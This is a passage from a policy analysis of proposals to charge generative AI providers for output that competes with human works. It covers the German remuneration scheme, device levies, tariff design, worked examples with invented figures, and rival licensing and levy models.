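For commissioned writing, the effect of AI can be seen in job postings, before any text is written. Demirci and colleagues found a significant drop in postings for writing and image jobs on freelance platforms after ChatGPT and image generators appeared, according to *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025). The drop is good evidence that clients replaced works of the same kind, because they had previously paid freelancers for this work. But the Demirci study dates from 2023, and a client who no longer advertises a job may have hired a regular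 copywriter who now works faster with AI. That would hurt other copywriters, but the client would still be paying a human author.

### Creators who use AI, and sales that nobody lost

The German test assumes that one can tell human works from AI outputs, but many creators combine the two. A survey by the distributor Ditto Music, listed in *Dream machine* (2026), found that 48% of artists use AI to make music, though fewer than in 2023. In *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, Parker, Carr and colleagues (2025) collected 337 musical works whose makers had used AI for tasks such as composing, sound design and lyrics. The researchers work for Stability AI, which develops generative models, and a collection of AI-assisted works cannot show how common the practice is. It does show that musicians do much more with these tools than generate a track and upload it.

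Suppose a songwriter writes her own melody and generates a drum track for it. The drum track may have taken a job from a session drummer, but it also helped her finish the song. The AI provider might owe money for the track, and the songwriter might both receive a share of that money and contribute to it through a higher subscription price. In the Amazon study, the detector's score includes every passage that it does not label as human-written, so a novelist who had a chatbot polish each chapter could be grouped with someone who generated a whole book.

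Drexl adds that publishers and other companies in the copyright industry increasingly use AI, which hurts their authors. A payment to rights holders could therefore go to a company that replaced an illustrator with AI, as well as to the illustrator. Partly for this reason, he favors paying only authors.

Cheap generation also creates uses that would not otherwise exist. A bakery that generates a jingle may never have considered paying a composer, so counting every generated jingle as a lost commission would greatly overstate composers' losses. The Amazon researchers point out that book buyers may gain from lower prices and more choice. Some scholars compare generative AI to photography, which changed artists' work and created new professions. That may happen again, but new professions for some artists would not compensate illustrators who have lost their clients.

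AI's effect is hard to isolate because the technology reached almost every creative market at about the same time, leaving few unaffected markets for comparison. Advertising budgets, fashions in fiction and changes to a platform's recommendations also affect sales. The studies above give a legislature some reason to expect harm in particular markets, but they do not provide a reliable figure for how much of a novelist's lost income a provider should replace.

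### News summaries and the press publishers' right

News differs from fiction because a chatbot's answer can replace a specific article on the day it is published. The news media part of the German submission addresses the resulting loss of visits.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, examined the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits where one appeared. The study covered all kinds of websites, and searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so the difference does not measure what newspapers lost. Still, it fits the publishers' complaint, and a reader who gets the answer from the summary has less reason to click.

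The press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive lets publishers based in the EU forbid online services from copying their press publications or making them available to the public, for two years after publication. It does not cover links, single words, very short extracts, or private, non-commercial use by individual readers. It also does not protect the facts in an article. Drexl describes its purpose as sharing benefits, and journalists have a claim to part of what publishers earn from it.

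A chatbot can therefore take a visit away from a newspaper without infringing this right if it reports the facts of a freely accessible article in its own words, as the Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google* suggests. The examination that Germany wants would most likely address this gap and whether publishers can enforce the right they already have.

Extending the right to facts would be a poor way to close that gap, because the first newspaper to report a minister's resignation could then charge everyone else for mentioning it. A payment on output would leave the facts free for anyone to use, but it would need a rule to decide which answers count as news, since chatbots also explain how resignations work and who the minister's predecessors were.

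### The American idea of market dilution

American lawyers have been trying to count the same kind of harm as "market dilution". In fair-use cases, the effect on the market usually means that the new product replaces the original. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office argued that the effect can also include dilution, though it called this "uncharted territory". For example, a developer might copy romance novels to train a model that produces thousands of new ones, and readers might then buy fewer of the originals, even if none of the new novels resembles a particular old one.

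The idea came before a court the same year in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case that 13 authors brought over the use of their books to train Meta's language model. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted the theory but ruled for Meta, because the authors had presented no adequate evidence of such harm. As Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon summarise his reasoning, authors would have to show:

1. that the system can generate substitutes for their books, now or soon;
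2. that those substitutes compete in the same markets;
3. what this does to sales, and whether the effect is likely to grow;
4. how the threat differs between a world in which developers may copy their books and one in which they may not.

The experiment with the 28 writers provides evidence on the first point, and the Amazon study on the second and third. The judge expected famous authors to suffer little and unknown ones to suffer most. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, because their readers liked imitations of very distinctive authors. But this does not refute the judge, since people who like an anonymous passage in Rushdie's style may still want a book by Rushdie, whereas few readers are looking for Clara by name.

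William Alsup, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, rejected the dilution argument. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Supporters of the argument answer that an AI system produces books at a scale no school could match, and that its developer copied the originals first.

Dilution depends on copying, whereas the German proposal would charge for the competing output itself. In the United States, a large number of AI novels can help make the earlier copying of authors' books unlawful, but a developer that copied none of those books owes the authors nothing, even if it takes many of their readers.

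The judge's fourth question is the hardest for authors to answer. If a developer could train an equally good crime writer on licensed books and out-of-copyright works, Clara would lose the same readers, and the copying of her novels would not be the cause. Neither the Amazon study nor the reader experiment tested that possibility, and the German scheme would not require Clara to rule it out.

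## Who would pay, how much, and who would receive the money?

The public accounts of the German submission give no rate and no rule for dividing the money. The closest working model is Germany's levy on copying devices, which dates from the 1960s.

### The levy on phones and computers

Under section 54 of the Copyright Act, manufacturers, importers and dealers are all liable for the levy. For music and film, nine collecting societies, including GEMA and VG Wort, collect the money through a joint office called ZPÜ. Manufacturers report how many devices they have sold, and ZPÜ charges a set amount for each.

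The levy on music and film brought in €199.1 million in 2025, according to ZPÜ's *Transparenzbericht 2025*. Phones accounted for €77.0 million, PCs and disc burners for €57.4 million and tablets for €42.2 million. More than half of the total is an estimate, because manufacturers had not yet reported their sales for the second half of the year. VG WORT's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* lists another €60.5 million for the copying of texts, so the levy yields roughly €260 million or more a year.

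Rights holders' income from the levy varies from year to year. ZPÜ collected more in 2025 than in 2024 but paid the collecting societies less, €199.0 million instead of €223.5 million. GEMA's income from the levy fell from €56.8 million to €50.6 million. The total income of VG Bild-Kunst, the society for visual artists, fell by €7.3 million, mainly because it received less from private copying and device levies, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2025*.

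The rate for each device comes out of a negotiation:

1. The collecting societies try to agree on a rate with an industry association.
2. If they fail, they can go to an arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. The board can commission a survey of how much people copy with the device.
3. A side that rejects the board's proposal can go to court, and the case may reach the Federal Court of Justice or the EU's Court of Justice.

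This can take more than a decade when a new kind of device appears. VG Wort claimed the levy on printers sold from 2001, but the Federal Court of Justice did not accept in principle that the levy covered printers until 2014. Cloud storage is a current example. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that rights holders must receive compensation for private copies in the cloud, but nobody in Germany was paying for them at the start of 2026, according to *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates* (Schulz and Zimmermann, 2026), a statement from the umbrella organisation of German cultural associations.

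The justice ministry commissioned a 693-page study of the levy system, *Angemessene Vergütung insbesondere im Bereich Streaming und Plattform-Ökonomie* (2025), from the consultancy DIW Econ. According to Schulz and Zimmermann's summary, the study rejects replacing the levy with tax money or a general "culture contribution". It suggests smaller changes, such as capping the levy at a share of the device's price, for example 5%. Schulz and Zimmermann doubt that a cap would help, because the parties would still need surveys and would argue about how to interpret them. Schulz and Zimmermann suggest adding a second chamber to the arbitration board, which has repeatedly had more cases than it could handle.

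They also suggest keeping the last agreed rate in force until the parties or a court set a new one. That would protect authors' income from phones, but an AI payment would have no earlier rate to keep. Unless the legislature set a provisional rate, Clara could wait years for her first payment.

The companies that pay the levy want a more radical change. In *BMJV-Forschungsvorhaben*, Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, criticises the study for not measuring what the present system costs and calls for independent research into tax funding. The ministry is separately examining whether the current law on collecting societies has made setting the levy faster, according to Bitkom's *Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026).

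### What should the bill be based on?

A phone is easy to charge for because someone sells it once and can count it. An AI service has no such obvious unit.

Revenue is probably the easiest figure to check, since companies already keep accounts and tax records. Staats suggests charging operators a percentage of what they earn from output. That amount is harder to determine when a company sells AI together with something else. If an office package includes an AI writer, the provider can attribute most of the price to the spreadsheet program. A free chatbot that draws people to the company's other products may have no revenue of its own.

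Since September 2024, GEMA has offered a revenue-based licence for providers of generative AI in the German market, wherever they trained their models. Under GEMA's *Two components*, a provider pays 30% of its "net income" from the model, which seems to mean revenue rather than profit, since GEMA's examples are subscription fees and other receipts. A service that earns little or nothing owes a minimum fee based on how much output it produces. Anyone who later uses the generated music commercially, for example as background music, pays separately, and creators must receive at least as much as they would for purely human music.

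The minimum fee is a sensible way to charge free services, and the German scheme would need something like it. The 30% rate is a weaker precedent because GEMA is asking it for a licence that includes training, whereas the German scheme would charge only for output and let developers train on open works for free. GEMA's rate also covers only music. If the owners of recordings, books, pictures and films each asked the provider of a general-purpose chatbot for 30% as well, the claims would add up to 150% of the chatbot's revenue.

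Some private music licences also charge for training, for generating songs and for using those songs afterwards, according to Welp (2026), a lawyer at GEMA. Under some deals, the songs are supposed to stay on the platform that generated them, which limits how far they can compete elsewhere.

Providers can also count outputs, and many already do because they bill business customers by the amount of text or the number of pictures. A charge per output would cover free services too, but four drafts of a birthday poem would cost the provider four times as much as one. Providers could also reduce the charge by combining several short texts into one long output, unless the tariff was based on words or minutes. To distinguish crime stories from spreadsheet formulas, someone would have to inspect what people ask for, which raises a privacy problem.

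Counting users would be less intrusive. EU law already requires most online platforms and search engines to publish how many people in the EU use them each month. But a charge per user would be the same for someone who looks up a recipe and someone who generates ten thousand songs. A provider could also avoid part of the charge by selling access to other businesses, whose customers never open an account with the provider.

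Computing power is a poor measure of how much AI output competes with authors. Generating video takes far more computation than generating prose, so a provider charged by computing power would pay a lot for a short clip and almost nothing for a crime novel. European authorities also cannot easily check how much computing a data centre in Virginia does for users in Cologne.

Charging providers a percentage of their EU revenue, with a minimum fee for output they give away free, therefore looks most workable. The share of output that competes with human works would probably have to be estimated from surveys, like those on how much people copy with their phones.

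### An example with invented figures

Suppose a provider earns €2 billion a year from customers in the EU. Surveys attribute 20% of that to output that competes with human works, and the tariff is 10% of that part. The provider owes €40 million. The collecting societies deduct 15%, close to the 14.1% overall cost ratio that GEMA reports for 2025, which leaves €34 million. If 500,000 rights holders qualify, the average payment is €68 a year:

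€2 billion × 20% × 10% × 85% ÷ 500,000 = €68

All of these figures are invented except GEMA's cost ratio. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Changed assumption | Provider pays | Average per rights holder |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | €40 million | €68 |
| EU revenue of €1 billion | €20 million | €34 |
| 5% of revenue counts as competing | €10 million | €17 |
| 50% counts as competing | €100 million | €170 |
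| Tariff of 5% | €20 million | €34 |
| Tariff of 30% | €120 million | €204 |
| Societies deduct 5% | €40 million | €76 |
| 100,000 rights holders qualify | €40 million | €340 |
| 2 million rights holders qualify | €40 million | €17 |

Making the collecting societies much cheaper to run would give the average rights holder only €8 more. The payment can vary tenfold depending on how competition is defined, and the number of claimants affects it even more. Someone would therefore have to decide early whether people who publish one short story, or authors outside the EU, should also be paid.

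Ten providers of this size would pay a total of €400 million a year, and the average rights holder would get €680. That would be useful extra income for a mid-list novelist, but not enough to live on.

### When would opting out pay better?

If Jonas opts out, he loses his share of all ten providers' payments. His licence fees from all developers together therefore have to make up for €680 a year. He also has to consider what it costs to look for a deal and how likely he is to get one. In purely financial terms, opting out is better if:

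chance of a deal × licence fees − cost of seeking it > collective payment

If seeking a deal costs Jonas €500 a year in time and legal advice, and he has a 5% chance of getting one, he would need licence fees of €23,600 a year to break even. If the deal were certain, he would need €1,180 a year.

A music company's catalogue might attract 5% of the collective payments, or €17 million. If the company spends €1 million on negotiations and has an 80% chance of a deal, its break-even fee is €22.5 million. Its catalogue is worth as much in the scheme as the works of 25,000 average rights holders, so the fee is equivalent to €900 per average rights holder, compared with €23,600 for Jonas. Most of the difference comes from Jonas's lower chance of a deal. With an 80% chance, Jonas would break even at €1,475.

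These sums assume that other people's choices do not affect the collective payment. If providers owed the same total however many works remained open, and half of the claims left the scheme, the remaining claims would double in value. Clara would then benefit when large catalogues opted out, but providers would object that they were paying the music company for a licence and still paying the full levy. If the tariff instead fell whenever a catalogue left, Clara would gain nothing from its departure.

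### Dividing money that nobody can trace

The societies would first have to divide the money between books, music, pictures and films. Senftleben suggests that one society could receive the payments and pass on shares to the others. The division would be simple for a song generator, but for a general chatbot the societies would need to know roughly how much of its competing output is text and how much is pictures.

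Each society would then need another way to divide the money, because it cannot observe how much each work is used. It could base payments on past earnings. If the average rights holder in the example earns €10,000 a year from her works, Clara, who earns €8,000 from her novels, would get €544, and a bestselling author who earns €800,000 would get €54,400. Earnings are fairly easy to check, but this method would give the most money to famous authors, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* expected AI competition to hurt them least.

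Payments based on library loans, streams and broadcasts would also favour popular works, but they would reflect what people use now, not only what once sold well. An equal payment for every work would help Clara, but it would also reward somebody who registered a thousand generated novels as his own. A society could not rely on software to catch him, since detectors can miss text from specially trained models.

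The choice also depends on who has the votes. VUT (2026), the association of independent German music companies, discusses a possible direct payment to musicians for streaming. GVL, the society for performers and record labels, distributes money by broadcast minutes and decides by a 60% majority. VUT argues that representatives of classical and orchestral musicians permanently hold that majority and have little interest in paying for a switch to streaming data. A society could face the same problem with AI money if the members who gain from its current distribution method also decide whether to change it.

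Senftleben replies to the objection that distribution would be too complex by pointing out that large media companies have the same problem when they divide income from a training licence among their authors. That is a fair answer, and collecting societies at least have to publish their distribution plans.

### Authors and their publishers

A payment to "rights holders" could go to authors, publishers or both. VG Wort used to pay publishers a fixed share of its levy income, up to half. In *Hewlett-Packard Belgium v Reprobel* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a country could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation for copying unless it required the publishers to let the authors benefit from it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against VG Wort's practice in 2016, and the society had to reclaim several years of payments from publishers.

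The 2019 Copyright Directive allowed member states to resume giving publishers a share of the compensation for uses that the law permits without a licence, and Germany did so in 2021. Authors now receive at least two-thirds unless the collecting society sets a different split. It is unclear whether a payment for AI output that does not copy anyone's work would count as such compensation, so a new law would have to set the split itself or risk another *Reprobel* dispute.

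The split also gives authors and publishers different reasons to opt out. Suppose a book publisher's catalogue would attract €17 million in collective payments, with about €11.3 million going to the authors and €5.7 million to the publisher. An AI company then offers €14 million for a licence, which the publisher and its authors would share equally. The publisher would gain €1.3 million and the authors would lose €4.3 million. If the publisher holds the exclusive digital rights, it decides whether to opt out and accept the offer.

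### How would the societies know who had opted out?

A collecting society could not simply look up which works are open to text and data mining, because Jonas's robots.txt file does not cover copies on other sites. A song can also have a composer, a lyricist and a record label, and one may have opted out while the others have not.

The societies, which already keep large databases of works, could ask members to declare each work open or closed when they register it, and then share the list with developers. GEMA told the Bundestag that AI companies should have to contact societies that hold such databases, and it opposes a central opt-out register. Relying on the societies would leave out many rights holders, including most people who write blogs or post photographs, because they don't belong to one.

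Some members might claim the payment while blocking AI crawlers. A society could check a sample of their websites, but it would also need a rule for honest mistakes, such as an old robots.txt file that a web designer set up years ago. If each check cost €10, an invented figure, checking all 500,000 rights holders once a year would cost €5 million annually. That is small compared with the €340 million left from ten providers' payments after the societies' deduction, so getting reliable records is likely to be harder than paying for the checks.

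GEMA has opted out for its whole repertoire, so on a literal reading of the German scheme its members would get nothing. It could withdraw the opt-out, or let each member choose between GEMA's AI licence and the collective payment. Letting members choose seems fairer, but it would leave GEMA with a smaller repertoire to license.

### Foreign providers, open models and firms in between

GEMA's AI charter (2024) would tie payment to where companies offer a tool or its output, even if they trained the tool on synthetic data. This would give a collecting society a claim against a provider in China, but the society would still have to collect the money. The device levy deals with this problem by making importers and dealers liable, so if a Chinese phone maker does not pay, ZPÜ can claim the money from a wholesaler in Hamburg.

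An AI service used in a browser has no wholesaler to charge. The AI Act requires many foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and a new law could make that representative liable for the payment. The law could also require app stores or payment companies to withhold the money. Bitkom already opposes making more kinds of company liable for the device levy, so it would presumably oppose these measures too. A provider with a free website and no business partners in Europe would be very hard to charge.

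Collection is imperfect even in the device market. At the end of 2025, ZPÜ had €115.8 million in unpaid claims against manufacturers and importers. Much of that may be for the latest half-year, but ZPÜ had also written down its claims by €26.7 million because some companies might not pay.

Open-weight models are easier to charge for when a company runs them for others. If a German cloud firm hosts a Chinese model and sells access to it, a collecting society could bill the cloud firm as the provider. For people who run such models themselves, a surcharge on computers could at least distinguish between consumer and business devices, as ZPÜ's rates do. Even separate rates create work, because some buyers are due refunds, for which ZPÜ has set aside €13.6 million.

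Many companies also build products on another firm's model, which could lead to double charging. Suppose an app in Munich sells generated crime stories for €10 million a year and pays €3 million of that to the company whose model writes them. At a tariff of 10%, with all the stories counted as competing:

- Charging both companies on their full revenue would raise €1.3 million, although readers spent only €10 million.
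- Charging only the model company would raise €300,000.
- Charging only the app would raise €1 million, but the societies would have to find every small firm with such a product.

A credit like the one in value added tax would avoid the double charge. The model company would pay €300,000 and the app company €700,000. The German proposal refers to providers of generative AI services, which could describe either company. Staats's charge on professional operators could also apply to an advertising agency that uses a chatbot for a client. Charging such users would bring in companies that earn money from output, but would also create many more bills.

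### Who bears the cost?

In the invented example, the payment is 2% of the provider's EU revenue. If the provider passed all of it on to customers, as Cornelißen expects, a €20 subscription would cost about 40 cents more. The effect would be much larger for a song generator whose entire output competes with human music. To keep the same income, it would have to raise the price of a €10 subscription to about €11.10 at a 10% tariff, or about €14.30 at 30%.

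A provider can pass most of the cost on to its customers, including authors and musicians who use AI themselves, if its competitors pay too. If a foreign rival avoids the payment, a provider that raises its prices may lose customers, so it might have to accept a lower profit or leave the market. A minimum fee on free output could lead a provider that earns nothing from free users to limit how much they may generate.

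## How does the proposal compare with licensing, opt-in and other levies?

Under the German scheme, an author can have a share of a collective payment or the right to refuse AI training, but not both. Most rival proposals reject this trade-off. Large rights holders prefer to keep the right to refuse and negotiate their own prices, while Initiative Urheberrecht wants authors to have both. Open Future and the French AI company Mistral would remove much of the right and charge AI companies instead. Creative Commons would keep the right and spend a levy on shared resources. Technology associations want no new payment.

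Licensing has the most support among organisations that answered the Commission's call for evidence, which closed on 25 June 2026. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) counts the positions in all 432 responses, which a language model had sorted. Of the respondents, 125 preferred direct licences, 76 preferred licences through collecting societies, and 49 put the author's prior consent first. Forty opposed any new payment, and only seven, including Open Future, supported a levy on AI providers. Open Future treats these counts as orders of magnitude. Rights holders sent 241 of the responses, so the result partly reflects who answers consultations.

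### Individual licences

Supporters of licensing want rights owners and developers to negotiate the price. A developer that badly needs a catalogue may pay more for it than it would under any general tariff, and the owner can attach conditions. Senftleben, who favours a collective payment, concedes that authors under contract with a large company may earn more from its licences than from a flat rate.

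Direct deals also have the practical advantage that publishers and record labels hold digital files of the works in their catalogues and can hand them over as soon as they have signed. A collecting society manages rights in the same works but, as Senftleben points out, doesn't necessarily have copies.

The two deals Schwarzkopp names, Warner Music's with Suno and Universal Music's with Udio, each also settled a lawsuit. The companies have not disclosed the licence prices. Those prices would be a poor guide to what training data is worth in an ordinary sale anyway, because Suno and Udio were also paying to end a court case against a wealthy opponent.

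Clara has no such leverage because she never opted out, so developers don't need to buy a licence from her. Jonas has leverage, but negotiating separately with thousands of authors like him could easily cost a developer more than their books are worth to it. Senftleben therefore sees a high risk of a winner-takes-all outcome.

An author whose publisher signs a licensing deal with an AI provider may still get nothing from it. If she sold her rights for a single fee, her contract gives her no obvious claim to a share of the money. Copyright law lets authors demand fair pay despite such contracts, but Senftleben cites research showing that many don't because they fear nobody will work with them again.

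The Dutch language model GPT-NL has the same problem, although its developers set out to treat rights holders fairly. Its news publishers receive nothing in advance and share 50% of the licence revenue once the model is on sale, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, so they will earn little if few customers buy it. The Dutch authors' union considers it unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will receive any of the money. The example suits the blog post's argument for a levy, but any revenue share in an untested product carries the risk of low returns.

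Collecting societies could bring smaller rights holders into the market. AEPO-ARTIS (2026), which represents performers' collecting societies in Europe, argues that AI providers need access to enormous catalogues, and that the societies exist to license such catalogues and divide the income among many people. Collective licensing would make small repertoires much cheaper to license, but developers could still refuse to sign. GEMA has offered an AI licence since 2024 and still went to court with OpenAI and Suno.

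Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* similarly criticises the European Parliament for not explaining how to get the functioning licensing market it wants. The Deutscher Kulturrat also wants licences to come first, but asks the EU to examine a statutory payment for output alongside them.

### Permission before training

Initiative Urheberrecht's *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), a statement to the Bundestag on behalf of about 140,000 authors and performers, demands that nobody train AI on a protected work without permission, which would reverse today's default.

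The Initiative thinks the opt-out fails at every stage, from marking copies of a work to punishing developers that ignore the marks. Marking is especially hard for individual authors, because somebody else usually publishes their work.

The Initiative would object to an opt-out system even with better technology. Like Staats, it expects most rights holders to opt out once they easily can. It argues that they would then be doing paperwork to regain protection they should have had from the start.

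Artists have an interest in controlling their work as well as in being paid for it. Someone who has written a memoir about her dead brother, for example, may not want an AI model trained on it at any price. The Initiative quotes the constitutional lawyer Udo Di Fabio, who wrote a study for GEMA, on the link between artistic freedom in a market economy and an artist's power over her own work.

Collecting societies could grant licences, or whole industries could agree on standard contracts, so developers would not have to contact each of the 140,000 people separately. The Initiative suggests extended collective licences for journalism, which let a society also license the works of people who aren't members. It wants a payment for output on top of the licence, similar to Staats's model, and payment for past training before the time limits for claims run out. Denmark's culture minister has backed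 an expert group's recommendation to return to opt-in.

Opt-in works badly for texts whose owners nobody can find. For example, a long forum post about repairing a dishwasher may be original enough for copyright, but its author may have written it under a pseudonym years ago. Open Future argues that opt-in would make large parts of the public web practically unusable for training and put developers in the EU at a disadvantage.

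According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, benchmarks so far suggest that GPT-NL, a model trained without unlicensed material, cannot compete. But a small national project would probably trail the leading laboratories whatever data it used, so these results don't isolate the effect of asking permission.

The Initiative replies that licences would help AI companies too, because today's legal grey area causes the uncertainty they complain about. That is a good answer for companies that want newspapers or novels, but it doesn't help those that want material like the dishwasher post.

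Senftleben also warns that taking AI training out of the mining exception would not automatically make it unlawful. The mining rules are the only place where the EU legislature has confirmed that copying works for analysis falls under the exclusive right. Without them, a court might conclude that training needs no permission, although developers would still need licences for works that their models memorise. The Initiative's demands would avoid this problem because the law would either create a separate right over AI training or state clearly that one already exists.

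Even that right would not normally cover training in California, so for many of the leading models the Initiative would depend on its proposed payment for output. Like GEMA, it also wants the law to presume that a developer used a work, but some indication of use, such as a similar output or a crawler's visit, would be enough to trigger the presumption. The Zurich lawyer Martin Steiger reported in October 2026 that Switzerland was preparing a law that would combine a payment, a duty to obtain licences and a reversed burden of proof.

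### Open Future's price for the European market

Open Future thinks no licensing market, however well it works, can cover most of the content models learn from. In a discussion paper of 10 November 2026, it proposes replacing permission with a condition for selling AI in Europe.

A company that commercially supplies access to an AI model in the EU would have to pay if the model was trained on publicly available content, regardless of where the company has its headquarters or where the model was trained. It would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. In return, rights holders could no longer use Article 4 to opt publicly available content out of training.

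Open Future's own summary of the paper gives no percentage and lists the unit of use for "deemed model access" as unsettled. The term presumably covers products such as an office package with a built-in AI writer, where the customer never buys access to the model separately.

Research would be exempt, as would developing a model and releasing it under an open-source licence. The duty would begin when someone sells access to such a model. Open Future has not yet decided exactly which models count as open.

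The larger part of the fund would go through collecting societies to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Nobody could waive the claim, so a publisher could not make Clara give hers up in a contract. A fixed share would go to those who look after public content, including libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. Open Future calls this share "significant" but does not give a figure.

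Under the proposal, Jonas could no longer use robots.txt to keep the free chapter on his website out of AI training. He would have to remove the chapter or put it behind a login. The scheme would not cover content behind a paywall or another access control, so he could presumably keep licensing the e-books that readers pay for. It also would not cover chatbots' live retrieval of web pages, so news publishers could still seek separate payment for that.

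A photographer would face a harder choice, because putting her pictures behind a login would also hide them from potential clients. Music companies would need to know whether a song on YouTube counts as publicly available, since anyone can listen to it but YouTube has a technical barrier against downloading.

Kluwer Copyright Blog defends the loss of control because rights holders would get a statutory claim to a share of every commercial provider's revenue in exchange for the right to refuse individual developers. A licence brings in money only from developers willing to sign one. Clara would clearly gain, because she has never used her right to refuse.

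The scheme's big advantage over Germany's is that nobody has to decide what competes with a human work. But it would also charge for many uses that no author would see as competition, such as a bank using a model to sort complaints. Developers had some influence on the scheme. Open Future takes sole responsibility for the paper but consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, both of which would gain easier access to training material.

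In a December 2025 working paper, India's government proposes a related design, a mandatory payment for AI training linked to revenue. Collecting societies would pass the money on to registered rights holders. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises the paper for leaving out the wider information commons. Wikipedia would get nothing, and an unregistered novelist apparently wouldn't either.

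### Mistral's offer

In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, published in the *Financial Times* on 20 March 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, asks for a charge on his own company's products. He calls the opt-out "unworkable in practice" because copies of protected works keep spreading online even when their owners have opted out. He also complains that American and Chinese companies train under looser rules at home and then compete with European developers.

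His levy would apply to all commercial providers that place AI models on the European market or put them into service there, including foreign ones. AFP reports that Mistral suggests a rate of 1.0% to 1.5% of revenue. The money would go into a central European fund that invests in new content and supports the cultural sector.

The provider in the earlier example, with €2 billion in EU revenue, would pay between €20 million and €30 million a year at Mistral's rate. That is not far from the €40 million under the invented German tariff, although Mistral's levy would apply to all of the revenue and the German tariff only to the part from competing output.

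In return for the levy, Mistral wants protection from liability for training on material that is accessible on the web. Companies could still make direct agreements with the owners of data. Open Future reports that Mistral, in its answer to the call for evidence, limits the levy to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge general collection of data. Developers would still need licences for retrieval and for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised collection.

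The shield could be worth a lot to developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit by authors. At Mistral's top rate of 1.5%, a company would need revenue of $100 billion to owe that much in a year. The settlement was a single payment over pirated books, so the two sums aren't directly comparable, but they show why a developer might find the levy cheap. A European shield would not stop lawsuits in America, and it might not even stop claims like GEMA's over memorised songs.

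Mistral has its own reasons to want protection. In February the French news site Mediapart reported that the company had trained on protected works including *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral told AFP that it respects opt-outs, but that very popular works appear in so many places online that they are difficult to exclude completely. If that is true, it supports Mensch's point about the opt-out, though a developer has an interest in believing it.

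Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) reports that Mensch considers the levy a win for both creators and AI companies. Creators as a group would probably get something, but Clara would have no claim of her own because the fund is supposed to pay for new work. She might apply for a grant for her next novel, but she would earn nothing for the novels used to train the models.

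### A fund without a claim

In its October 2026 list of demands, Creative Commons describes its idea as "levy, no remuneration right". Creative Commons and Communia would keep both the mining exception and the opt-out, and put a levy on commercial AI systems to finance an "information ecosystem fund". Under this model, Jonas could still refuse and negotiate exactly as he does now.

Leaving out a remuneration right makes sense given what models learn from. Much of this material is in the public domain, comes from public authorities or carries an open licence. Volunteers who write Wikipedia articles have already allowed anyone to reuse them, and most never wanted payment. But running the servers costs money, and AI crawlers add to the load. A fund could pay for this shared resource, whereas a remuneration right would send money to people with a personal claim.

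The fund would do little for an illustrator who has lost her clients to an image generator. Creative Commons can answer that she still has copyright, including the right to opt out and sell a licence, but a generator trained on other people's pictures can still take her clients. The fund would also need a body to choose which projects to support, and open knowledge organisations would have a stake in its decisions.

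### No new payment

In June and July 2026, months before dpa reported on the German submission, technology associations argued against new payments and licensing duties in general. They did not address Hubig's scheme.

In *Update on AI & Copyright?* (2026), Bitkom says that an organisation that may lawfully read something should also be allowed to analyse it at scale. It points out that cybersecurity, healthcare and research rely on the same mining rules as generative AI. A restriction aimed at song generators could therefore also affect a company that scans documents for signs of a cyberattack.

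CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, makes an economic case for keeping the mining rules. Its paper *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) cites a study by the consultancy Implement reporting that models trained only on public-domain data can lose 50% of their performance in complex reasoning. CCIA Europe also warns that undermining the mining rules could cost Europe up to €600 billion a year in lost gains. In its response to the European Parliament's report, it calls mandatory permission a "compliance tax" and says it would hit start-ups hardest, because they cannot negotiate complex licences with major publishers.

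These arguments against closing off data have little bearing on a levy, since a developer that pays a levy can still train on the same texts. The German scheme would also reward authors for leaving their works open. The 50% figure is not a fair test of opt-in either, because a developer under opt-in could add licensed material to public-domain works.

CCIA Europe's better argument against a levy is its objection to using copyright as an "industry subsidy". If an AI service copies nobody's expression, the payment needs another justification, and the association sees none. It prefers voluntary deals, which it says are already emerging, and warns that forced arbitration would be slow and would benefit intermediaries more than creators. The litigation over the German device levy makes the warning about slowness hard to dismiss.

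CCIA Europe expects rights holders to negotiate, but it also insists that EU copyright rules do not apply to training outside the Union. It opposes further disclosure duties and any legal presumption that a developer used a work. On those terms, Jonas would have very little to bargain with when a developer trains in California.

The association says a presumption of use is technically impossible to implement. Anthropic's settlement, with its searchable database of works, suggests otherwise, although a list of downloaded books is much easier to produce than a list of every text in a web crawl. CCIA Europe argues more convincingly that developers need to know about opt-outs well in advance, because choosing data and training a model often takes 12 months or longer and they cannot rearrange the collection halfway through.

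BSA (2026), an association of software companies, asks the Commission to finish gathering evidence before it decides whether new law is needed. This is reasonable, but waiting harms authors if they are already losing readers to AI. Not all developers agree with the associations. According to Open Future, France Digitale, which represents French start-ups, has asked the Commission to explore an exception with no opt-out and compulsory compensation.

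### The models side by side

| Model | What triggers payment? | Can authors refuse training? | Who gets the money? | What needs proof? | Does it reach training abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German proposal | A service generates content in the EU that competes with human works | Yes, but they lose their share | Rights holders who allow free training | That the output competes | Yes, through the output |
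| Individual licensing | A contract | Yes, by opting out | Whoever signs, then authors if their contracts provide for it | Copying, if a developer ignores the opt-out | Only if the contract covers it or foreign law requires a licence |
| Opt-in | A licence for training, plus a payment for output | Yes, without doing anything | Authors and other rights holders | Copying, with the help of a presumption | The output payment would, the training licence mostly would not |
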